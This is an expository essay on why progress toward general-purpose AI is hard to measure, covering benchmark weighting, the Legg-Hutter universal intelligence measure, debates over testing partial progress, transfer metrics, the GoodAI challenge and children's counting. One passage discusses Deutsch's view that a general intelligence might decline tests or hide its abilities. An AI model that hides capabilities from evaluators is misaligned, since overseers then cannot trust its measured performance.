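# Why progress in general-purpose AI is hard to measure once the designer no longer fixes the goal

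## Fixed goals, broad goals and self-chosen goals

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) usually measure progress by giving a system tasks and scoring the results. This works well for a narrow system, which is built for a single task, such as playing chess or sorting mail by postcode. It works less well for a general-purpose system, which its makers intend for many tasks, including some they did not foresee. Nobody can list those unforeseen tasks in advance, so researchers have to score the system on other tasks, and the first difficulty is choosing which ones.

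Progress is easier to measure when the designer fixes the goal, as in chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. A loss counted as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. Training adjusted a neural network to predict this result more accurately from any position, and to bring its first guess at a move closer to the move that a longer search preferred. Together, these two aims made up AlphaZero's *training objective*, the quantity that training pushes a system to improve.

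Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero by having it play games and rating it on the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how their games will go. They plotted its rating against the number of training steps to get a *learning curve*, which is a plot of performance against training time, data or model size. AlphaZero's rating passed that of Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, after 300,000 steps, or about four hours. The fully trained program then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none.

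The designers wanted a program that wins at chess, the training rewarded winning at chess, and the test consisted of chess games. A rising curve is therefore progress, with two minor caveats. Frequent draws compress the top of the Elo scale, and the match result applies only to games played at one minute a move on particular machines. Chollet (2019) states in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a task score is the right measure of success if and only if handling that task, as first specified, is all that anyone wants from the system.

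The condition fails as soon as someone wants a system to do more than one task. DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but it trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy's rating does not measure skill at Go. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) points out that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, could not apply its skill to another problem without substantial human reprogramming. It makes the same point about Watson, IBM's quiz-show winner, which would have needed new programming and newly scored data before it could work in insurance.

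### How the goal comes loose

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, an exact objective that is irrelevant to most of the model's users. Each prediction is scored in bits. The score is one bit if the model gave the piece that actually came next a probability of one half, and three bits if it gave one eighth. A lower average is better. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reported that the best text compressors of the time needed about 1.5 bits per character of English and that people needed about 1 (compression and prediction are mathematically the same problem). They also wrote that it was not clear that a powerful compressor would easily turn into a general-purpose AI. Companies now build general-purpose assistants on text prediction, so this doubt was a poor forecast, but it still applies to measurement. Users choose their goals after the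 model is trained, and if one of them wants a contract summarised, a tenth of a bit saved per character does not show whether the summaries improved.

To find out how well a model handles contracts, somebody has to test it on them. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for example 500 contracts with questions and known answers. A *held-out task* is one that the developers kept out of training to test generalisation, such as questions about leases when the only contracts in training were sales contracts. *Transfer* is the effect of learning one task on the speed or quality of learning another. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, by Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, gives the example of a driver who learns a new kind of motor vehicle faster because they already know another.

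A language model's user eventually states a goal, but an autotelic agent generates its own goals and practises them. Its success rate is hard to interpret because the agent can reach 100 per cent by choosing easy goals, and a falling rate may mean that it has moved on to harder ones. An evaluator can set her own test, but that measures how well the agent does at her goals, which it may never have had a reason to practise.

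It may be impossible, even in principle, to state the goal in advance. Bieger and colleagues write that researchers have no consensus on the purpose of adaptive systems, and that there cannot be one because the possible applications are countless. They call the search for a single test, or even a standard battery of tests, futile. The physicist David Deutsch goes further and holds that a general intelligence has no specifiable function at all. Adams and colleagues met a practical form of this problem at a 2009 workshop, where they tried to draw a roadmap to human-level AI and found that they had neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed destination. They settled on the stages of child development, which gave them milestones in the order humans reach them, though a machine need not follow that order.

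### Why more tasks do not settle it

The natural reply is to test on many tasks and take the average. It is a sensible reply, and most of the field works this way. Suppose two systems have these scores out of 100:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 90 | 60 |
| Translation | 70 | 60 |
| Trip planning | 20 | 55 |
| Average, equal weights | 60 | 58.3 |
| Average, trip planning counts for half | 50 | 57.5 |

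A is ahead when the three tasks are weighted equally, but B is ahead by a larger margin when trip planning counts for half. If trip planning has weight w and the other two tasks share the rest equally, A's average is 80 − 60w and B's is 60 − 5w. These are equal at w = 4/11, or about 36 per cent, so raising the weight on trip planning just over three percentage points above equal weighting reverses the ranking.

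The overall scores can change even if nobody changes the weights. Suppose trip planning is split into booking trains and booking hotels, and each system scores the same on both as it did on trip planning. A plain average over the resulting four tasks gives the bottom row of the table. Now suppose that A and B are the same system before and after a month of further training. We can't say whether that month brought progress until someone decides how much trip planning matters. The exception is a system that improves on some task and gets worse on none, because then the change isn't a loss under any choice of weights.

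The choice of tasks can change which model wins on real benchmarks too. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) used the SuperGLUE scores of more than 55 models to rank them on every possible subset of the benchmark's eight language tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed with one another on the top three places. Six is still a small share of the models, and the gaps between them were probably small and easy to overturn because many were variants of one architecture. But a leaderboard is meant to rank models even when the gaps are small.

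Testing on held-out tasks does not remove the problem. Dehghani and colleagues found similar instability in the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which measures how well a model adapts to unseen image tasks from a few examples. Its 19 tasks use photographs, medical scans and scenes whose structure the model has to work out. These tasks are new to the model, but someone still chose them for the benchmark.

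A better way of combining scores than averaging them might help on some benchmarks. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) points out that a plain mean treats unlike metrics as if they were the same kind of thing. It borrows voting rules from social choice theory, the study of how to merge many people's preferences into one decision, and treats tasks as voters and models as candidates. Such rules are subject to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no rule for merging rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of mild-looking conditions in every case. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for benchmarks on which the metrics agree enough to make the theorem less of an obstacle, for instance where all the models fit along one shared line and each metric has a single favourite spot on it. There is no reason to expect such agreement among tasks as different as arithmetic and trip planning. *Benchmarking on Tasks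 That Matter* (2026) aims only to shrink a large pool of datasets while preserving the ranking that the whole pool gives, so it inherits whatever choices went into the pool.

Another objection would hold even if everyone agreed on the weights. Chollet argues that developers can reach nearly any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score may reflect those more than any ability to learn something new. Legg and Hutter had made a similar complaint about IQ tests for machines, that a program with special routines for number sequences and verbal analogies could earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless outside the test. Bieger and colleagues propose measuring the learning itself, including its speed, what the system retains and what transfers, whereas most tests measure performance only once. That seems like the right thing to measure, but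 evaluators still have to choose which tasks the system learns.

### A measure over every computable task

Legg and Hutter tried to get rid of the picking altogether. They began with a sentence distilled from some 70 earlier definitions: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To bring in goals without fixing one, they gave each environment a reward signal, a number that tells the agent how good its situation is. The agent always seeks reward, and the environment determines what earns it. In one environment that may be a correct guess at how many of two tossed coins will land heads, in another a win at chess. The formula is

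Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action for any history of observations, rewards and actions;
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward;
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1;
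- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment;
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal computer, the *reference machine*;
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter follow Occam's razor and give simpler ones more. Each extra bit in the program that describes an environment halves its weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 30-bit one about a billionth. Deep Blue does very badly on this measure, because chess carries little weight and the machine can do nothing else. It ranks below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

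The environments still have weights, which now depend on the reference machine. In the earlier *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter fixed one machine because switching to another changes K by at most a constant. But K is in an exponent, so a constant of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. They later acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

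In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how much the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. In one possible environment, a particular first action brings full reward for ever and any other brings none. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight, every agent that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999, whatever it does afterwards, and every other agent scores below 0.001. By a related construction, any computable behaviour, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They call their machines unnatural, and a defender of the measure could exclude such machines, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The choice of reference machine therefore affects the score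 in the same way as the choice of weights in the table of three tasks.

Nobody can calculate the score either. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces this to the halting problem: no general procedure can tell whether a given program will ever finish, so there is no general way to rule out that some shorter program, still running, describes the same environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that it is "only a theoretical definition" and look for a workable substitute. Legg and Hutter had suggested generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length, perhaps with a version of complexity that also counts running time. Such a test uses a finite sample of environments and a particular machine to define program length, so it is still a list of tasks that somebody decided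 how to draw up.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Anyone who uses the measure therefore assumes that performance on simple tasks reflects general ability. People make the same assumption, less openly, when they treat an early score as a forecast.

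Legg and Hutter give an example of how early performance can be misleading. One agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another spends 80 cycles exploring, earning 0.2 on average, and then knows how to earn 1.0 every time. At cycle 80 the totals are 72 and 16, with no sign that the explorer will catch up. It does so at cycle 640, and by cycle 1,000 it leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how long the task lasts, and someone has to decide that too. The example raises two questions about any learner, whether a child doing sums or a language model with a published score. One is whether early performance on simple tasks predicts later ability, and the other is who chose the tasks that count.

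## The claim that partial progress toward general intelligence cannot be tested

Legg and Hutter's exploring agent looked weak at first but eventually overtook its rival. Some researchers make the stronger claim that a project to build a general intelligence could be most of the way to success and still show almost no progress on any test. If they are right, nobody outside the project can distinguish it from one that is making no progress. The people running any failing project could use the same claim to excuse their lack of results, so the assumptions behind each version of it matter.

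### Ten parts that only work together

Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, observed that researchers had several reasonable tests for a finished artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as fooling human judges in a text chat or getting through university on the same terms as a human student. They had no agreed test for being halfway there. Candidates included working out how to make coffee in an unfamiliar American house, answering questions about a story, and learning an arbitrary video game from experience. For each of these, some researchers felt sure that only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others expected that somebody could build a narrow program to do it. The only way to find out was to have a lot of people try hard for a long time. Three years later, Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*,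 a survey of the field, still called measures of partial progress "more controversial and problematic" than measures of final success.

Goertzel and Wigmore suggest that partial progress is hard to test because of the nature of general intelligence itself. They call a property of a system *tricky* if it depends so sensitively on how the system is built that a small change can destroy the property. General intelligence may be tricky because of what they call *cognitive synergy*, the need for several components to work together. In their example, a system with all ten of its necessary components has human-level intelligence, one with eight is badly impaired, and one with six or seven may be able to do hardly anything.

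They also suppose that for any given task, there is some program that is much simpler than any six of the ten components and does the task much better than those six can. They call the combination of synergy and this supposition *tricky cognitive synergy*. They believe the supposition because a component that has to cooperate with nine others must handle whatever the others send it as well as do its own job, which makes it harder to build than a stand-alone program. They had found this in their own project, OpenCog, which combined several memory systems, each with its own way of learning.

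If tricky cognitive synergy holds, a narrow program will beat the partial system on every intermediate test. Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that developers shouldn't worry much about getting impressive interim results, because two-thirds of such a system may be no more useful than two-thirds of a brain. They offer this as a qualitative argument and say they have proved nothing.

If only the supposition about simpler programs is true, the half-built system loses every contest, but its own scores can still rise from month to month, and its developers can plot them. Synergy hides the progress. If a system with six components scores as close to zero as a system with two, the curve stays flat while the team does more than half of the work. Even then, a system with eight components that works badly would score noticeably above zero, so tests might detect the last part of the progress. How much warning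 that gives depends on the numbers, which Goertzel and Wigmore chose for illustration.

Brain injuries offer some evidence for and against this claim. A reader who assesses injured patients commented under the essay that damage to any of several regions can impair working memory because those regions have to work together, which fits the idea of synergy. He also wrote that psychologists can reliably measure problems with planning and organisation in such patients, so a brain with a damaged part still produces meaningful scores. The analogy is loose, though, because these brains were complete before the injury, unlike an AI still being assembled from parts.

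If two teams have each built six components, and one team's all belong in the eventual system while the other's are useless, both teams will score near zero on everything. Both can blame the components that are still missing. Under this argument, outside tests cannot distinguish a failing project from a promising one. Goertzel accepted a narrower version of the argument in the discussion below the essay. People who trust a particular approach can measure progress within it, for instance by checking off the components, but they lack a measure based purely on what the system accomplishes, which a sceptic could accept without believing in the design. Checking off components is not much help to a funder who doubts that those ten are the right ones.

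In the same discussion, Goertzel predicted that most AGI programs would do very poorly on a wide variety of tasks not announced in advance until they reached a critical level of completeness. Their abilities would then jump, and steady progress would follow. A system that started weak on such tasks and improved gradually would be evidence against this prediction.

### A mind that can decline the test

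Deutsch's objection would stand even if developers could build a general intelligence one useful piece at a time. His 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* compares such a system with a chess program. Every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's 1948 design, he writes, came from confining the search more tightly to moves likely to reach a fixed goal. A general intelligence could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide not to, play the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent another game. It creates its objectives as it thinks and keeps revising them, so it has "no fixed, testable criterion" of successful output.

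A general intelligence could also refuse to show what it can do. It might comply or rebel if someone threatened it with punishment. Deutsch treats disobedience as a mark of general intelligence and recognizes that nobody can test for it. He imagines a school that makes disobedience a compulsory subject, with daily lessons and a test at the end of term, where pupils might deserve extra credit for not attending.

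The lack of a fixed criterion does not by itself make testing impossible. People have no specifiable function either, yet a driving test still measures how well they drive, whatever their other goals. Refusal is a more serious problem, but it mostly affects low scores. These are ambiguous because a system may be hiding an ability, but it can't solve a new problem with an ability it doesn't have. To refuse a test, a system must also understand it and prefer to do something else, and a half-built system that fails every test probably isn't capable of that yet.

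Bieger and colleagues describe the same difficulty with children. A child left alone with a multiple-choice IQ test may answer the questions, tick the boxes in a pretty pattern or ignore the test. They suggest giving the child a reason to do well, or inferring from the child's behaviour which task it was attempting. That inference assumes some competence, since a clumsy attempt at one task can look like an attempt at another.

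Deutsch's objection to partial tests rests on a different premise, that what a program can do today does not measure how close its design is to one that thinks. He makes this point when discussing the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a program and tries to tell whether it is a person. A developer might try to improve the program by lengthening the time for which judges remain unsure. This assumes that the program gets closer to being a person as that time grows, and Deutsch sees no reason to expect this. He also rejects the hope that adding more and more predetermined functions will eventually amount to generality.

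If that is right, failing and promising projects look alike until one of them produces a thinking system, and even the developers can't tell which components they have completed before then. Deutsch shares Turing's expectation that people will know a general intelligence when they see one, but says this won't help anyone build it. The premise rests on Karl Popper's account of knowledge, in which thinking consists of guessing explanations and criticising them. Someone can accept that account and still expect a program to get better at guessing and criticising gradually, and the essay gives no strong reason why it couldn't.

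Deutsch has since accepted at least one test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that a future model, GPT-8, might solve quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum physics, and then explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch would find this convincing. He holds that people show they are general intelligences through their history of choosing what matters to them, so the choice of problem counts as well as the solution. This test is for a finished system and provides no way to score a GPT-7 that solved half the problem, or one that solved all of it because a physicist had asked.

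### A method that looks unimpressive until late

A minority of AI safety researchers doubt that today's language models will lead to an AI that outdoes people at nearly everything. They expect it to come from a different learning method, closer to the human brain's, whose progress would be hard to see. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates what people have written. The new method would do little of that, so it would start with almost no ability and improve from there, as AlphaZero did in chess. People would also compare it with language models, and nobody would find it impressive until it did something language models could not. By then, on this view, most of the research would be done. One version of the argument, published in 2025, puts the remaining research at 30 person-years or less and the time at no more than about two years.

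Supporters of this view point to the human cortex, which they see as a fairly uniform learning system, simple enough for its design to fit in a small genome. People have used it to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how it works, and the simulations built on those theories do nothing useful. Even if one of these theories were nearly right, its simulation might look no better than the others.

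Critics reply that weaker versions of the new method would come first, and that developers would combine them with language models to get some benefit early. They also point out that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. Another objection is that evolution works by small changes, which mostly have to be useful when they appear. The brain must therefore have developed through many separately useful steps, so it should not need all its parts in place before any of them are useful.

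Engineers may not copy the parts in the order they evolved, which answers the evolutionary objection. The steam engine developed through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. Likewise, whether partial work on Goertzel and Wigmore's ten components shows up in tests may depend on the order in which a team builds them. A team that knew a good order could have a working system at every stage, though finding that order could be a large part of the problem.

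The argument holds only if the first impressive result comes shortly before the finished system. There are decent reasons to expect a long early period without impressive results, but fewer to expect the remaining work to be quick. One critic granted that the early part might be hard and asked why the later part shouldn't be hard too. The system would also look unimpressive mainly beside language models, which had a head start. Its developers could compare it with last month's version and see it improve. An outsider choosing among dozens of small research projects would have a harder time, because most of them will fail and the promising one may look much like the others.

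### Measuring how quickly a system learns

So far this section has considered what a system can do at a given moment, but a half-built general system might do badly at every task and still learn its fifth much faster than its first. In the comments under Goertzel and Wigmore's essay, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore suggested judging a system by how it had learned a skill, and ignoring any skill without a learning history.

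Suppose two learners take on eight related tasks, and an evaluator counts the lessons each needs. The narrow learner carries nothing over from one task to the next and needs 40 lessons every time. The general learner spends a long time on the first task but learns things it can reuse.

| Task | Narrow learner | Running total | General learner | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 150 | 150 |
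| 2 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 210 |
| 3 | 40 | 120 | 30 | 240 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 20 | 260 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 10 | 270 |
| 6 | 40 | 240 | 10 | 280 |
| 7 | 40 | 280 | 10 | 290 |
| 8 | 40 | 320 | 10 | 300 |

Until the eighth task, the general learner needs more lessons in total than the narrow learner. An evaluator who stopped both after 240 lessons would find that the narrow learner had mastered six tasks and the general learner three. But the number of lessons the general learner needs for a new task falls from 150 for the first to 60 for the second, and it learns the third faster than the narrow learner does.

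That is an early sign, but it doesn't show whether the general learner will catch up. If the number of lessons it needed per task had levelled off at 60, it would have fallen another 20 lessons behind with every task and never caught up. If the number had levelled off at 30, the totals would have been equal at the fifteenth task. After two or three tasks, the evaluator can see that the number is falling but has to guess how far it will fall.

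The later tasks may also be easier. To rule this out, the evaluator must compare the learner with a second copy that goes straight to the later tasks. Bieger and colleagues base their measures of transfer on this kind of comparison.

- *Raw performance transfer* is how well the system does Y after training only on X.
- *Performance loss* is how much worse it does Y than X at that point.
- *Performance gain* is how much better it does Y, after the usual training on Y, if it trained on X beforehand. This takes more time in total.
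- A *fixed-budget* comparison keeps the total time the same. One copy splits it between X and Y, and the other spends it all on Y.
- *Raw knowledge transfer* is the least knowledge that the system must add, after X, to reach a chosen level on Y.
- *Training time transfer* is the time that earlier training on X saves in reaching that level on Y.
- *Composite time transfer* also counts the time spent on X.

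Suppose an untrained copy of the general learner would also need 150 lessons for the second task. Learning the first task then saved the general learner 90 lessons on the second. But the two tasks together took 210 lessons, so teaching the first task only to help with the second would take longer than teaching the second directly. Over all eight tasks, the general learner needs 300 lessons, whereas eight untrained copies would need 1,200 if every task were equally hard from scratch. If the untrained copy instead learned the second task in 60 lessons, nothing would have transferred, and the falling numbers in the table would be misleading.

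Transfer can also be negative. A system may learn something from X that interferes with Y, or lose its skill at X while learning Y. Researchers call a severe loss of the earlier skill *catastrophic forgetting*. A complete test therefore has to include X again after the system has learned Y.

Measuring learning helps most with the argument about a new learning method. An outsider could give several obscure systems the same series of tasks and see which one learns later tasks faster, even if all of them are weak compared with a language model. It helps less with Goertzel and Wigmore's argument, because if a system with six of its ten components can't learn even one task, there is no speedup to measure. Measuring learning also requires the system to accept lessons, and a system that can decline a test can decline those too.

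A developer could also fake the result. When Loosemore proposed his test, Goertzel replied that someone could program in the finished skill and have the system reveal it in stages, like a child growing up. Goertzel thought a varied set of unannounced tasks might prevent this, and wrote that such a test had "promise" but was complicated.

### CommAI and the General AI Challenge

Baroni, Joulin and colleagues at Facebook proposed a test along these lines in *CommAI* (2017). The test gives a machine a continuous flow of new tasks, with no separate training and test phases, and measures how much data it needs for each. The machine receives one bit and sends one bit at every step, so it has to discover that groups of bits form letters and that letters form instructions.

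In the simplest set of tasks, CommAI-mini, the learner receives a description of a pattern and must decide whether a string of letters fits it. If the description is "AB or CD", ABAB fits. If it is "HL and RM and BT", all three pairs have to appear. The "or" tasks require the learner to remember several groups of letters, and the "and" tasks also require it to check that each group has occurred. A learner that has mastered the "or" tasks should therefore need fewer examples to learn the "and" tasks. Later sets add "not", or require the learner to produce a string that fits. The letters change every time, so memorising answers does not help.

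Baroni and colleagues conjectured that the machine learning methods of the time could not solve these tasks without astronomical numbers of examples. A current language model would not be a fair test of this conjecture, even if it answered every question correctly, because it has already been trained on an enormous amount of text. The conjecture was about how many examples a learner needs without such training. Chollet's notion of skill-acquisition efficiency, the amount of skill gained from given prior knowledge and experience, is meant to account for such differences.

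GoodAI, a company in Prague, turned the CommAI tasks into a public contest, the first round of its General AI Challenge. *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence* (Rosa and Feyereisl, 2016) explains the thinking behind it. Rosa and Feyereisl wanted a machine to learn gradually, using each skill to acquire the next, so that a teacher would not have to specify one overall goal at the start. Similarly, parents teach a child to walk and open doors long before anyone knows whether she will need to reach an airport by herself or become a dentist.

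*General AI Challenge Round One* (Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues, 2017) sets out the rules of the competition. At each step the environment sent the agent one byte of data and a reward of −1, 0 or 1, and the agent sent one byte back. To solve one instance of a task, the agent had to collect a set number of positive rewards without a negative one in between. To complete the task, it had to solve a set number of instances in a row, each within a limited number of steps. The agent then moved on to a harder task, with no signal that the task had changed. Entrants could train their agents on a public series of tasks, but GoodAI tested them on a hidden one, so that agents with built-in answers would fail. The main prize was for the agent that completed the whole hidden series in the fewest steps, within 24 hours.

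The rules also defined gradual learning. Write ρ(α, T₃) for the number of steps that an agent α needs to solve a third task from scratch, and ρ(α₁₂, T₃) for the number it needs after learning the first two. The agent shows gradual learning if

ρ(α₁₂, T₃) < ρ(α, T₃)

which is the same comparison as in Bieger and colleagues' training time transfer. To show that it had not forgotten the second task after learning the third, the agent had to solve it again in no more than a constant multiple of the steps it needed before. Feyereisl and colleagues admitted that meeting the inequality did not guarantee that gradual learning had truly occurred.

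Rosa (2017) reported in *Results and Evaluation for Gradual Learning Round of the General AI Challenge* that more than 500 people from 56 countries registered, but only 13 entries arrived. According to GoodAI's *Gradual learning*, eight entries included a working agent. None of these agents completed the hidden series, and the best completed close to 25 per cent of the tasks. GoodAI did not award the $15,000 first prize for the fastest agent. A jury looking for the most promising idea also chose no winner, and divided $7,000 among four finalists.

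This is hard to interpret because the agents may have lacked any general ability to learn, or some may have needed more time. GoodAI noted that some entries used the full 24 hours on the first task. In the eight-task example, the general learner spends half of its 300 lessons on the first task, so an evaluator who stopped it after 140 would see the same result as from a learner that would never succeed. The main prize made this problem worse by counting every step from the beginning, even though Rosa and Feyereisl had written that once a system has a skill, it no longer matters how long the skill took to discover. Entrants could have done the slow learning in advance on the public tasks, where nobody counted the steps, but then the score would partly reflect how much prior training an agent had.

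One result does suggest that partial progress was detectable. Members of the GoodAI team judged the papers describing the entries before they saw how the agents had performed. The agents from the four entries with the best-rated papers also did better than the rest in the objective tests. With only eight agents this is weak evidence, and it doesn't show that any of the four designs was on the way to general intelligence. The jury said that the entrants had more work to do to demonstrate that.

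Other contests gave credit for partial success more directly. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* asked for algorithms that could use earlier experience in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, and 229 teams submitted entries. The best scored 4,692 after training, out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000. The top entries had tuned or extended existing algorithms, and the points scale showed improvement that a requirement to finish everything would have hidden. Graded scores can also be combined with hidden tests. In a later GoodAI event, described in GoodAI's *Animal olympics results*, entrants knew only the names and brief descriptions of the categories, such as object permanence and causal reasoning, and saw one score for each. But a graded scale does not help if a system scores zero until it is nearly complete, as Goertzel and Wigmore fear.

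GoodAI planned its next round on gradual learning for 2018. Based on what it had learned, it would give agents more time on each instance of a task. It also considered letting an agent run for the full 24 hours only if it reached a certain task by an early deadline. That would have saved computing time but also cut off any learner that starts slowly and speeds up later, as children do in arithmetic.

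## How children learn to count and add

Children take about six years to get from reciting number words to adding small numbers from memory. In the United States, middle-class children can recite the words up to about "ten" shortly after they turn two, according to Carey and Barner's *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations* (2019). They start counting out sets of a given size at about three and a half or four. *Developmental brain dynamics of numerical and arithmetic abilities* puts the understanding behind this step slightly later, at four to five, and notes that children often count on their fingers. Children also do their first sums by counting. Under the Common Core, the school standards that most American states adopted, they should know every sum of two one-digit numbers from memory by the end of second grade, when they are seven or eight.

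### Reciting, counting and the Give-N task

A child may recite the number words and say correctly how many objects there are without understanding counting. For example, a girl touches three crackers, says "one, two, three", and answers "three" when her father asks how many there are, but hands him all three when he asks for two. She may have learned only that adults want to hear the last word again. Le Corre and colleagues (2006), in *Re-visiting the competence/performance debate in the acquisition of the counting principles*, call this a "last word rule" and note that children sometimes follow it even after a count in which they badly muddled the words or the objects.

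Psychologists therefore prefer the Give-N task, in which the child has a pile of toys and the experimenter asks for a particular number. If the child gets it right, the experimenter asks for one more next time, and if not, for one fewer. A child who can reliably (usually at least two times out of three) give one or two toys, but hands over a random handful when asked for three, is called a "two-knower". A child who can give any number she can count to has, by this test, learned the *cardinal principle*, that the last word of a correct count gives the number of objects in the set.

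Wynn (1992), in *Children's acquisition of the number words and the counting system*, followed 20 American children for up to seven months and tested them every five to eight weeks. They learned what "one" meant, then "two" some months later, then "three". But every child who could give four toys could also give five. Most children could do this by the age of three and a half. Wynn estimated that a child who knew only "one" or "two" would need about a year to reach this stage, which is longer than she followed any child. During that year children rarely count to find how many things there are, although they can already say the number words.

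Other researchers have found the same order many times, including among the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in Bolivia. The timing and the sudden last step have held up less well. Rousselle and Vossius (2021) repeated the study in French-speaking Belgium and asked for up to seven objects, while Wynn had stopped at five or six. They tested 34 children every four months, starting at age three. The averages below are calculated from the number of children at each level.

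| Age | Average highest number given reliably | Children who could give all numbers up to seven |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.9 | 0 of 34 |
| 3 years 4 months | 2.5 | 0 of 34 |
| 3 years 8 months | 3.4 | 0 of 34 |
| 4 years | 4.0 | 0 of 34 |
| 4 years 4 months | 5.8 | 20 of 34 |

The last column alone looks like a year without progress followed by a breakthrough. The middle column rises every time, though fastest at the end. Both columns describe the same children doing the same task, so much of the flat stretch in the last column comes from setting the pass mark at seven.

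Rousselle and Vossius also tested a separate group of 213 children aged three to six. Of these, 151 could give four or more objects, and Wynn's shorter test would probably have classed them all as understanding counting. But 52 of them could not give seven. Wynn also prompted children to check their answers by counting, which raises the number who pass. Rousselle and Vossius did not, and this may account for some of the delay.

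### Sudden insight or long practice

Carey had earlier proposed, in a theory she called *bootstrapping*, that the last step is an insight. A child first learns the small numbers by matching each word to a mental model of a small set, so that "two" applies to any set that matches {X, X} one to one. The child then notices that, for these numbers, the next word in the counting list means one more object. She concludes that this holds for the whole list, and so learns the meanings of "five", "six" and "seven" at once.

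Critics objected that the theory assumes what it sets out to explain. The words "one", "two" and "three" also fit a system that repeats, like the hours on a clock, so that "eleven" means one again. The critics argued that a child who never considers this possibility must already have something like the natural numbers in her head.

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, answered the critics with a working program that searches for a rule that takes a set of objects and returns a number word. One candidate, the two-knower's rule, returns "one" for a single object, "two" for a pair and no answer for anything else. The counting rule also returns "one" for a single object. For a larger set, it removes one object, finds the word for the rest, and returns the next word in the list. Given three objects, it removes objects until one is left, then steps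 up the list from "one" to "two" to "three". This rule is *recursive*, meaning that it uses itself as one of its steps.

The program compares rules by Bayes' theorem:

P(rule | examples) ∝ P(examples | rule) × P(rule)

The last term is how likely a rule is before the learner has heard anything. It favours short rules and penalises recursion. The other term depends on how well the rule matches the words speakers use. With a list of ten words and the program's typical settings, a rule scores 0.775 for an example if it returns the word the speaker used, 0.025 if it returns another word, and 0.1 if it has no answer. A rule with no answer for seven objects therefore scores higher than one with a wrong answer.

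These numbers show how steady learning can produce a sudden change. The penalty makes a recursive rule about 72 billion times less likely at the start. Suppose the learner knows "one" to "three" and hears people name larger sets. The counting rule gains a factor of 7.75 on the three-word rule whenever the speaker uses the right word, and loses a factor of 4 when the speaker doesn't. If speakers are right 77.5 per cent of the time, the odds shift towards counting by a factor of about 3.6 per example. If the two rules differ at the start only in the penalty, the odds change like this:

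| Examples of larger sets heard | Typical odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72 billion to 1 against counting |
| 10 | about 200,000 to 1 against |
| 20 | about 1.65 to 1 in favour |
| 25 | nearly 1,000 to 1 in favour |

After ten examples the learner has about half the evidence it needs, but a tester who showed it seven objects would see no sign of that. Tracking the odds would reveal steady progress, but nobody can measure them in a child.

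In the full simulation, Piantadosi and colleagues used number words in roughly the proportions parents use. The program went through the same stages as Wynn's children and then switched to counting. By 200 examples, the three most probable rules all counted correctly. The program could also learn a clock-like system if the examples came from one, but it did not do so from ordinary examples, because clock-like rules are longer and predict the wrong words for large sets.

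This shows that bootstrapping is possible without building in the natural numbers, but it is weaker evidence that children do it this way. The penalty for recursion is a free parameter. With no penalty, the program starts counting almost as soon as it has learned "one", and with a very heavy penalty it stays at "four" for a long time. Piantadosi and colleagues also built in the order of the count list and the ability to use recursion. They didn't build in an operation for going round in a circle, because they said there is no independent reason to think young children have one. Unlike the child in Carey's theory, the program doesn't draw an analogy from the small numbers. If its data contained only "one", "two" and "three", it would never start counting.

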